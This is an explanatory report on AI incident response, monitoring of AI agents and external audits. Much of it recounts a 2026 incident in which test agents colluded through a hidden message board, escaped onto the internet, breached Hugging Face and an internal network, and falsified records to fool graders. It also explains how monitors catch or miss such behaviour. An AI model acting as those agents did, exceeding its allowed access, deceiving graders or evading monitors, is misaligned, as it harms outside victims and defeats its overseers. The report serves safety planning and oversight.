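Both sides are measured from the moment the dangerous behaviour starts. Suppose an agent escapes, rents servers with stolen payment details and begins copying itself. After 24 hours (an invented figure), there are too many copies to find.

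| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Act | Total | Within 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People working alone | 12 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours | 28 hours | No |
| AI monitoring added | 1 hour | 10 hours | 6 hours | 17 hours | Yes |
| AI monitoring and AI responders | 1 hour | 10 hours | 1 hour | 12 hours | Yes |
| The same, with a named decision-maker and agreed rules | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 3 hours | Yes |

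AI systems could speed up detection by reading every agent's activity as it happens, and speed up action by disabling many accounts and servers at once. People still make the decision in a joint response, so they have to speed that up themselves, mainly by agreeing beforehand who decides and on what evidence. If the deadline in the example were 8 hours instead of 24, only the last arrangement would be fast enough.

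In several real incidents, most of the delay came before anyone could act. The UK institute stopped its agents within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports longer delays. An Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company did not detect it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. The article is an opinion piece by an executive at a security company that could profit from demand for better monitoring.

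These cases came to light slowly but did not cause irreversible harm. A faster incident would leave less time to respond. Participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

Nobody knows how long people would have before an AI emergency became irreversible, so the condition is more useful for finding the slowest step in a plan than for proving that the plan would work.

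### The ten American practices, stage by stage

The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover five stages and contain more detailed guidance for developers than the other plans discussed here.

The two practices on preparation cover technology and people. Developers should give an agent only the data, tools and network addresses its task requires, and tell it clearly where the task ends. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise developers to write down their responses to particular scenarios and build software that enforces them automatically. This lets developers make part of the decision in advance, when nobody is under pressure. Staff should run drills, agree how to score an incident's severity, bring in external auditors and give outsiders a way to report an agent's behaviour.

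For detection, developers should monitor the model, the software that runs it, the host computer and the network. They can also plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not. National Law Review notes that because an agent might attack the monitoring system, developers should keep the system's logs out of the agent's reach and treat the agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor.

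When an incident occurs, the response practices call for stopping the activity and preserving evidence, including the model's weights, its recorded reasoning and any actions the software refused to carry out. Automatic controls should shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones, which may have the same fault. Staff then cancel any credentials the agents used and remove hidden ways back in. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should also have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it.

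To recover from an incident, developers rebuild the system from versions they have verified, confirm that the monitors and shutdown controls work, and replay the recorded incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, they must also avoid rewarding the behaviour or making it harder to detect. For example, a model that is penalised only when a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor.

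The final three practices cover reports to affected parties, the government and the public, throughout an incident and after it. Developers should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including organisations it passed through on the way to its target. They should also voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to NIST and NSA, in addition to making any reports the law requires.

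ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports two remaining technical problems from the May workshop. Isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can use several connected services, and AI systems may behave differently when investigators try to reproduce an incident. Replaying a recording avoids the second problem, but it tests the controls against only one sequence of actions.

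### What outside victims still need

TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, such as Hugging Face or the Australian government's Medicare portal. None of these outside parties was training or testing the agent, so the practices were not written for them.

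Under the document, developers should notify victims and share timelines and transcripts with them, so the article goes too far when it says the document does not cover victims. But the article is right that victims get little help with what to do next. A developer can cancel only the credentials it controls, so if an agent has created an access token in a hospital's system, the hospital must find and cancel it. That requires records of which accounts and tokens acted on the hospital's systems, and TechRadar points out that the American list of what to monitor omits account and token activity.

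Evidence can also disappear when notification is slow, because companies typically keep the relevant records for 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. Under a 90-day policy, that would have left six days to save the earliest records.

### How three other plans compare

In RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) focus more on when governments should treat an incident inside a company as an emergency. They found no clear thresholds for that decision and no agreement on the best warning signs. They recommend a shared definition of loss of control, escalation procedures that developers rehearse, tracking of computing resources, and protection for employees who report concerns. They group their main recommendations under detection, escalation and containment, with no separate heading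 for recovery or outside victims.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has focused on limiting what an AI system can do before anything goes wrong. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends three checks. The first is whether the system would be used somewhere too dangerous, such as a power grid or a weapons system. The second is whether it needs a particular resource, such as internet access, and the third is what it is allowed to do with that resource. An agent might need to read a social media site, for instance, but not post on it.

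Stix and colleagues expect these limits to weaken as companies and governments find it profitable to give AI more access. They therefore want emergency plans that are wide-reaching and easy to activate, but they do not say who would do what. Their playbook also excludes "deviations", events that cause limited harm and are easy to stop. They set the upper boundary for deviations at about $1.4 billion in economic losses, so the incidents of 2026 described above would probably fall below it.

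China has the broadest framework, because its four phases come from a general emergency law that authorities already use for natural disasters, major accidents and epidemics. The phases are prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The 2025 guide for generative AI sorts incidents into ten categories and recommends monitoring a model's inputs and outputs in real time. After the open-source agent OpenClaw spread quickly in early 2026, Chinese authorities restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, and the national cyber emergency team warned that it might delete emails and production data.

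The guide is less developed for a catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues suggest additions, such as having computing providers watch for AI systems that copy themselves, and investigating failures without assigning blame. Their suggestions are for developers, regulators and computing providers, not for the organisations that an agent has harmed. They also say they are more interested in prevention than in limiting losses once a disaster has started, and they compare the first to fire-resistant building codes and the second to fire escapes.

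| Plan | Main strength | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Detailed steps for developers, including a safe restart | How victims should investigate and recover |
| Somani and colleagues | Escalation from a company to the government | A separate treatment of recovery and victims |
| Stix and colleagues | Limits on access before an incident | Who does what during an emergency |
| China's framework, as Zhang and colleagues describe it | An existing national system that covers all phases | Detailed measures for an AI catastrophe |

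### The objection from risk-taking

A response plan could make developers less careful. Economists call this moral hazard, as when people with insurance may take risks they would otherwise avoid. A company that trusts its shutdown system might run a dangerous test it would have cancelled without one. Mengesha acknowledges a related problem, "false confidence", in which organisations treat filing a plan as enough preparation. Some might file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out.

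Competition already weakens prevention, even without response plans. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic, citing collective action problems, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. So refusing to plan would not keep developers cautious, but a plan could still add to the pressure on them.

A response plan should never entitle a company to weaker safeguards. The American practices follow this principle, because senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk before a training run or test starts. Mengesha's proposed register might not, because one suggested reward for a good plan is "regulatory forbearance", meaning lighter enforcement, which a company could use to replace prevention with paperwork. A bond that the company forfeits if it fails to act as promised would be safer. Realistic drills would also reduce false confidence,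 if organisers record how long each decision took and whether the containment worked.

### When control cannot be regained

Another objection is that no plan can help in the worst emergencies, when people can no longer regain control. Somani and colleagues partly agree, warning that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

But many of the scenarios that worry researchers stop short of that point. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They classed eight of the 12 as difficult and costly but possible to contain, while the other four ended in human extinction.

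The two-thirds figure is a share of published stories, not a probability, so it does not mean that people could contain two-thirds of real emergencies. Extinction may also be over-represented because its cost is easy to calculate. Stix and colleagues had too little detail to measure how hard each event would be to stop separately from how severe it would be, so they used the same economic estimate for both. Their result shows that researchers often describe disasters short of extinction, but it is weak evidence that a response would succeed.

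The objection is correct about what happens after the deadline in the time condition. It is a reason to spend more on prevention and early detection, but not to abandon the response, because people may be unable to tell during an emergency whether the deadline has passed. If they assumed it had, they would also give up on emergencies they could still contain.

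## Monitoring AI systems for signs of danger

To detect an incident early, developers can watch several kinds of signal, and each shows a different part of what an agent is doing.

### What each signal can reveal

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's actions | Commands, changes to files, use of passwords | The purpose of an action that looks ordinary |
| Its written reasoning | What the agent is trying to do, and why | Anything the agent does not write down |
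| Network traffic | Connections to unexpected places | Misuse of a connection that the agent is allowed to use |
| Use of computing power | Unapproved copies of a model, or unusually long runs | Harmful work within an approved budget |
| Outside signals, such as victims' reports | Harm that the developer cannot see | Harm that nobody has noticed or traced |

Software can check an agent's actions before they take effect. OpenAI offers an "auto-review" mode in its coding product, in which a second model reads an agent's riskier actions and either blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI later ran this check on recordings from the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording. The check was not running during the intrusion because OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability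 without the usual safeguards.

An AI agent's purpose is often unclear from its actions alone. An agent that downloads a file may be following its instructions or looking for a way to cheat. Many models write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they act, and a monitor can read this text to tell which the agent is doing.

Records of computing use are most useful for finding activity that nobody approved. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to pay particular attention to ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring. Both would use computing power that the developer could not explain. But the agents in the July intrusion ran on computers that OpenAI had given them. Records of computing use could still have helped OpenAI decide which agents to watch, since those that reasoned for longer were more likely to take part.

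Some dangers appear only as a trend across many sessions. When OpenAI reviewed old training records after the intrusion, it found that one of the models involved had increasingly probed its surroundings for weaknesses during training. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour.

### From an alert to a decision

After the intrusion, OpenAI wrote new rules for alerts from its reasoning monitors. Suppose a monitor flags an agent using a stranger's password at 2:00 on a Sunday morning.

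1. The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, it pages whoever is on call.
2. The people on call read the agent's reasoning and actions. They can end the experiment immediately.
3. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The agent should therefore stop by about 3:00. The third step matters most because it settles in advance what happens when people are unsure. Without it, a tired engineer might let the experiment continue until the evidence was conclusive.

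This schedule has two weaknesses. It starts only when the monitor flags the behaviour, which may be long after the behaviour began, and the experiment may continue if nobody answers the page. In August 2026 OpenAI was still building software to stop evaluations automatically in that case.

### Why rare incidents are hard to find

Suppose a developer monitors 10 million sessions, and 10 of them contain a real incident. The monitor catches 99% of incidents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other sessions.

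- Real alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10.
- False alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000.

Although the monitor is very accurate, only about one in 1,000 of its alarms is real. Harmless sessions outnumber incidents by almost a million to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more false alarms than real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in a million.

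Adding a second check is usually better than making the monitor less sensitive, which would cause it to miss more incidents. Suppose a slower, more careful model examines every alarm and keeps 95% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. About 9.4 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so roughly one in 12 is real. If a person needs ten minutes to review each alarm, the total review time falls from almost 1,700 hours to about 18. The second check also helps protect privacy, because people read fewer users' sessions.

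The second check lowers the share of incidents caught from 99% to 94%. If it takes 20 minutes, every real alarm also reaches a person 20 minutes later, which could be too late in a fast emergency.

A developer can avoid most of that risk by pausing the flagged session during the check. In this example, one session in 1,000 would pause for 20 minutes, which most users would barely notice. Pausing a whole experiment for one alarm is much more disruptive. At the same error rate, an experiment with 20,000 agents would produce about 20 false alarms, and managers might soon want to relax the rule.

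These figures also depend on the second check not repeating the first one's mistakes. Two copies of the same model might well make the same mistake on a session, which is a reason to use a different model or a different kind of signal for the second check.

### The test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

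The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period around the attack. They found that agents were clearly instructed to use only the specified flaw. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran a version of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

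Some of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another on an internal service that supplied software, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

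By the time the agents attacked Hugging Face, they already had a way to produce correct answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says they developed a universal cheat within four hours. But they believed that an automated grader would also check how they had found each answer. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how this grader worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on a search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

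The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

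| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for each other and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed both late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the internal service | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI investigated, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
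| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and found exposed Hugging Face passwords | OpenAI did not detect this |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced the intrusion; OpenAI asked whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
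| 20–21 July | | OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source and told the public |

### How the two companies found the source

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. Its investigators also used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. They could tell that an autonomous system was responsible, but not which model it used or who was running it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that the company still had not publicly named the source of the attack.

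OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual account activity, but nobody connected it to Hugging Face at first. Responders then found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the passwords.

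Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the passwords because the attacker had taken them, and its investigators had seen the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) highlights that OpenAI discovered it was responsible while trying to get the passwords revoked. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement the next day.

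Hugging Face could not tell from its own records whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI had seen its agents misbehaving but did not know whom they had attacked. Victims' reports are therefore most useful when they include technical details that a developer can compare with its own logs.

### What monitoring missed

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. The June alert came within about a day of the agents gaining administrator access, and responders correctly traced it to the test and the message board. The failure was the decision to let the test continue.

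On 5 July responders found that someone had taken over the internal service. They closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. Another team had seen the board's messages in May, but the leaders of the July response did not understand their significance and repaired the service without dealing with the agents' behaviour. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC.

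The clearest gap in detection was that OpenAI's reasoning monitors mainly covered its employees' coding agents, not research tests like this one. The false-alarm problem does not explain this failure, because a monitor that caught only 1% of the 1,200 agents involved would still have flagged about 12 of them.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment itself, after using hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The assessment does not show how well they would detect unfamiliar behaviour. An earlier alert also might not have been enough, since staff had received one in June and let the test continue. The new rule to pause when in doubt addresses that failure more directly than better monitoring does.

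Responders on 19 July were also slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a group of OpenAI's servers. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

None of the agents tried to warn a person. METR and Redwood searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to do it. A clear reporting channel might help with the second problem, but these results give developers little reason to rely on agents to report each other.

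### How reliable written reasoning is

In July, reviewers could see from the agents' written reasoning why the agents acted, which the commands alone would not have shown. Many agents stated plainly that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents were less open in other records. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions, meant to convince the automated grader that the agents had solved their tasks properly. All the examples METR and Redwood found were small tests, and the agents often discussed the deception openly in their reasoning. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR and Redwood found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two accounts may refer to different logs.

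The investigators found little reasoning in the transcripts about how to hide from people. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so the investigators could not read everything themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case its summary failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR and Redwood did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. Their finding is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if people had read the same transcripts.

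Written reasoning may also become less useful for monitoring as models change. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. This weakens one of OpenAI's main responses to the intrusion, its plan to monitor reasoning wherever a model is connected to tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitors would have given more than a day's warning, but that estimate was for the July models and may not hold for Astra.

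If a monitor finds nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning, that is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. OpenAI is also adding decoys, more network monitoring, and sensors on its computers. These can work even if an agent's reasoning reveals nothing, but because they detect actions, they will usually give less warning than finding a plan in the agent's reasoning before it acts.

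## Outside audits and how open they can be

OpenAI itself assessed how early its new monitors would have caught the July intrusion. An external audit, in which an independent body assesses an AI developer's systems or practices, gives outsiders a better reason to believe such a claim.

### What "open" can mean

People who call for open audits may want any of these:

- Admission: independent auditors may come in and examine the company.
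- Access: the auditors see the model and the company's internal records, and not only the finished product.
- Publication: the public can read what the auditors found.

A company can allow one kind of openness in an audit without allowing the others. For example, it might show an auditor everything but forbid the auditor to publish any of it.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone cannot establish trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They therefore place the most emphasis on giving auditors access to those details. Several of them work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI companies and would get more work if auditing spread.

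### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor with black-box access, the same access a customer has, can only send the model questions and read the answers. They can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists, since a more skilful tester might succeed.

Developers can give auditors access to a version of the model without its safeguards, which shows what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed. With white-box access, auditors can also examine the model's weights and internal activity.

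None of this shows whether the company follows its own rules. For example, an auditor could have questioned OpenAI's model for months without learning that staff had let the hacking test continue after the June alert. To find such a decision, auditors need incident reports, decision logs and staff interviews. They also need records of computing power to rule out a training run that nobody mentioned.

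Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by access, time and the amount of trust involved. They roughly estimated the costs themselves.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks with one system; company statements taken largely on trust | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
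| AAL-2 | Several months, with direct evidence and internal documents | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years of continuous access to all models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
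| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

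At AAL-2, auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A developer determined to hide a dangerous incident could therefore probably do so at either of the levels that auditors can deliver now, which is a serious limit for emergency planning.

Audit results also go out of date quickly. A developer may change a model, its tools or its safety settings within days of the auditor's visit. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when one of them changes. Slow-moving matters such as safety culture might need a review once or twice a year, while software would have to monitor a model's behaviour continuously.

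### What publication could give away

A detailed audit report could help attackers by describing a company's defences and their weaknesses. In biology, even the test questions and answers may contain dangerous information. Competitors could learn from a report how a company trains its models. Publishing the test questions can also spoil later audits, because a developer can train its next model on them.

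Auditors can reduce the risk of leaks by working at the company's offices or on computers the company monitors. But a company that watches the tests can prepare for them, so the tests need protection too. One approach uses secure chips that hide the model from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the company. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

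Brundage and colleagues suggest different versions of the audit report for different readers. The board, senior executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes about what to remove. This is a reasonable compromise, since an attacker gains very little from knowing what an audit covered, how deep it went and whether the company passed.

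### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer claims that its automatic shutdown stops any agent within ten minutes of the agent leaving its permitted network. An audit of that invented claim, following the procedure that Brundage and colleagues recommend, might go like this:

1. Scope. The auditor and the company agree which claim to test. The auditor writes down in advance what would count as a failure, so that nobody can move the target later.
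2. Access. The auditor asks for the shutdown software, the logs of past alarms and interviews with on-call staff. If the company refuses any of this without a good reason, the auditor draws an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal.
3. Tests. The auditor chooses the methods, and checks that the system it is testing is the one the company really uses. It sends 50 test agents outside the network at unannounced times, including at night.
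4. Findings. The shutdown works in 46 trials. In the other four, the agent left through a service that the monitor did not cover. The draft report gives the result, the cause and anything the auditor could not examine.
5. Correction. The company can point out factual errors, and the auditor records its objections but decides the conclusion. The company then extends the monitor to the missing service, and the auditor repeats the trials.
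6. Publication. The board reads the full report. The public learns that the shutdown failed four trials and passed after a repair, but not which service the monitor had missed.

The company in this example could pass and still be unsafe, because the audit did not test whether managers would disable the shutdown when it interrupted important work. If an audit's scope is narrow, a company can meet the wording of a promise without meeting its purpose, so auditors need the freedom to widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

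### What METR and Redwood could see and publish

METR and Redwood Research reviewed a single incident, the Hugging Face attack, rather than a whole company, but their investigation raised the same questions as a full audit about who is let in, what they can see and what they can publish.

OpenAI invited Redwood's chief scientist and two people from METR to investigate at its offices. It first invited them for two days, but they worked there for six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026.

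They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair because many of the tasks were impossible, but it was also the one most likely to shift attention from the model to the test.

The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. The dates OpenAI set also excluded the agents' later takeover of part of the company's own research network.

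The Decoder lists what METR says a thorough investigation needs. OpenAI provided some of it:

| What METR says investigators need | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 with the agents' raw reasoning, most of them missing small parts |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
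| The ability to search the training data | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

OpenAI said that it had deactivated the research model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

An auditor who depends on the company for evidence must also consider what the company has left out. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had.

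To check the collection themselves, the investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this, METR estimates that the transcripts contained slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. This is a good way to detect selective disclosure, although OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

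OpenAI largely controlled what was published. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the research model and part of one agent's name. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

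METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators also knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. METR says this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their main conclusions. Brundage and colleagues had described the same problem in January, warning that assessors who need access to a company's future models may soften their criticism.

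The investigators still saw far more than outside evaluators usually did. In January, according to Brundage and colleagues, such evaluators rarely if ever received a model's written reasoning. However, the work falls short of AAL-2 because it took days instead of months and did not examine the company's safeguards.

The investigation also did not check OpenAI's own account. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the two reports came out on the same day and that METR had not seen OpenAI's before publication. The investigation therefore did not test OpenAI's estimate for its new monitors.

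### What companies have promised, and what is binding

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists them as Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the accord commits them to "four layers of controls and audits". The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) describes these as internal controls that track what the AI can do, internal teams to run those controls, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

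Hindustan Times reports in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* that the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The White House accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding", and El Cronista says it appears to have no legal force.

On 3 December, administration officials met the companies to set dates, which The Jerusalem Post gives in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

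- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announces how it will put internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January 2027, an independent committee of each company's board meets to review compliance. The companies said only that they "will aim to" do this.

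These dates cover the admission of auditors, but not what an auditor may see or whether anyone outside the company will read the findings. Each company also hires its own auditor. A developer could probably meet the December deadline by signing a contract for an AAL-1 review of a single model.

The government may ask for more. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* (2026) reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the federal AI task force, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. It also reports that the task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president. The task force was created on 4 October, so its deadline is 1 February 2027, one day after the deadline for the committees to meet. The recommendations will therefore draw on very little experience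 of how the accord works.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a developer, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These commitments are also voluntary. Embedded evaluators could be present when an alert arrives, whereas METR and Redwood began work more than two weeks after the attack ended. But people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share the staff's point of view. Financial auditing deals with this partly through cooling-off periods, which limit how soon someone can move between an auditor and a company it has audited.

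European rules come closer to making outside audits a legal duty. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is optional, but a company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues.

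Governments could also encourage audits without requiring them. They could buy AI services only from audited companies, or protect audited companies from some lawsuits. But legal protection would make a lenient auditor more valuable to a company with something to hide.

### Can auditors be honest about the companies that pay them?

The best evidence on outside audits comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator.

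The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for new ones:

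- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was often less than the measurements would have cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
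- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to make a false report of this kind, a fall of 23 percentage points.

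The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the normal variation in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' reports and found that the same firm was more truthful under the new rules. The improvement therefore came mainly from the incentives, not from a better choice of firms.

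The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

Under the White House accord, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. Certification and limits on repeat work did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, so similar rules might not be enough for AI auditors either. Brundage and colleagues have the same concern about finance, where they say auditing turned into rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis. They suggest that insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy could pay AI auditors instead, but do not recommend one because there is little evidence on which works best.

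The solution is harder to apply to AI, partly because pollution is easier to measure. A second team can return to the same chimney ten days later and repeat the measurement. Two AI auditors may use different tests, and the developer may have updated the model between their visits. The nearest equivalent would be a second auditor repeating the whole audit with the same access, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as a way for an oversight body to inspect auditors.

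Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Independent assessment of frontier AI depends on a handful of nonprofits and government institutes, which together probably have only a few hundred specialists.

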